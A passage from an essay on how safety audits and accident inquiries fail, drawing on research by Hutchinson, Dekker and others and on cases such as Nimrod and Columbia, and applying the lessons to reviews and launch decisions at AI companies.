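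*How audits fail according to accident investigations* (Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae, 2024) uses investigators' criticisms of audits to study what investigators think audits are for. For each criticism, it identifies the contrast between what the auditors did and what the investigators thought they should have done. If investigators criticise auditors for never visiting the control room, for example, they presumably believe that a visit would have revealed the problem. The method gives a good picture of investigators' expectations, but it can't establish that an audit meeting those expectations would have prevented the accident.

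*Audit masquerade*, by the same researchers, examined whether corrective actions, the changes that auditors tell an organisation to make, dealt with paperwork or with serious hazards. Its subtitle gives the conclusion that audits "provide comfort rather than treatment for serious safety problems". Introducing Hutchinson's work in the magazine Safeguard, Bateman summarised it as finding that audits did not effectively detect the weak signals that precede a disaster. Power had predicted something similar when he called audits rituals.

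Audits may drift towards paperwork because faults in paperwork are easier to prove and fix. An auditor with two days on a site can prove that a form lacks a signature, and the manager can fix it within days. It is much harder to prove that a safety valve is the wrong design, and the manager will argue about it. On The Safety of Work, a podcast that discussed both papers with Hutchinson, one speaker said that it is hard to notice weak signals, or be curious about them, unless something really stands out.

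Some paperwork matters for safety, so a count of paperwork findings can make audits look worse than they are. If a maintenance manual gives the wrong pressure for a tank, correcting the manual removes a hazard. A missing signature can also be the first sign that nobody did the inspection. Still, separating paperwork findings from other findings is useful and easy. The board of an AI company could sort the findings from last year's reviews by what staff changed in response, such as a document, a test, a safeguard or a launch. If 45 of 50 findings led only to a revised document, the reviewers are probably spending their time on the wrong things.

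Work by Hutchinson and his colleagues gives some reason to expect that the yearly audits of AI developers in Illinois will produce long lists of small deviations. The auditors could counter this by using part of each audit to follow a single dangerous capability from the first test to the launch decision.

### What inquiries leave out

Accident inquiries are a biased sample because they examine only cases that ended in disaster. If nine out of ten safety cases are careless, about nine out of ten accident inquiries will find a careless one, even if careful ones prevent no accidents. To learn whether care makes a difference, researchers would also need to know how many aircraft that never crashed had careless safety cases, but accident inquiries don't cover those aircraft.

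Inquiries follow accidents, so they also miss the safety cases that worked. If a safety case leads engineers to move a hot pipe, the flight is uneventful and no inquiry follows. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins note that there is little empirical evidence for the benefits of safety cases, despite many claims by their supporters. The engineer Nancy Leveson has suggested that safety cases can do harm even if their cost is ignored, but this is also hard to establish, because the harmful cases are the ones that people investigate. Haddon-Cave, who spent nearly two years investigating one of the worst examples, still considers safety cases "invaluable" when used properly.

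Hindsight also changes how warnings look. An investigator who knows that foam destroyed Columbia can pick out every message about foam from thousands about other things. Shuttle managers had seen foam fall off on many flights, and the shuttle had come home each time. Treating that record as evidence of safety was bad reasoning, because luck on earlier flights did not make the next one safe, but it was not obviously stupid at the time. Dekker (2002), in *Reconstructing human contribution to accidents*, advises investigators to work out why people's actions made sense to them given what they knew then, because a list of the things they failed to do explains very little.

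The Nimrod review criticises ten individuals by name, according to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*. But the project team's leader faced large cuts, constant reorganisation and two wars, and the aircraft had flown for decades. If most people in his position would have skimmed the reports, replacing him would not have helped much. Other organisations can therefore learn more from the inquiry's evidence about budgets and supervision than from its judgements of character.

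Some parts of these accounts depend less on hindsight. BAE's staff knew in 2004 how many hazards they had left open, and QinetiQ's staff knew they had not read the reports. JPMorgan's figure of $6.3 billion was on record months before the bank announced its losses. Such facts show that an organisation can have the right information and an official check and still not connect the two, though they do not show how often assessments fail.

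The comparison with AI companies is also limited because these inquiries had an obvious event to explain. A burnt-out aircraft or a $6.2 billion loss leaves no doubt that an assessment was wrong. If an AI model's safeguards fail and nobody notices, there will be no inquiry, and the company may keep citing the assessment as a success.

No one will hold an inquiry into OpenAI's decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra. An AI company could investigate a few of its own decisions to cancel a launch, as thoroughly as Haddon-Cave investigated the loss of the Nimrod. It could establish who first noticed the problem, how many people passed the finding on, who argued against it, and how close the company came to launching anyway.
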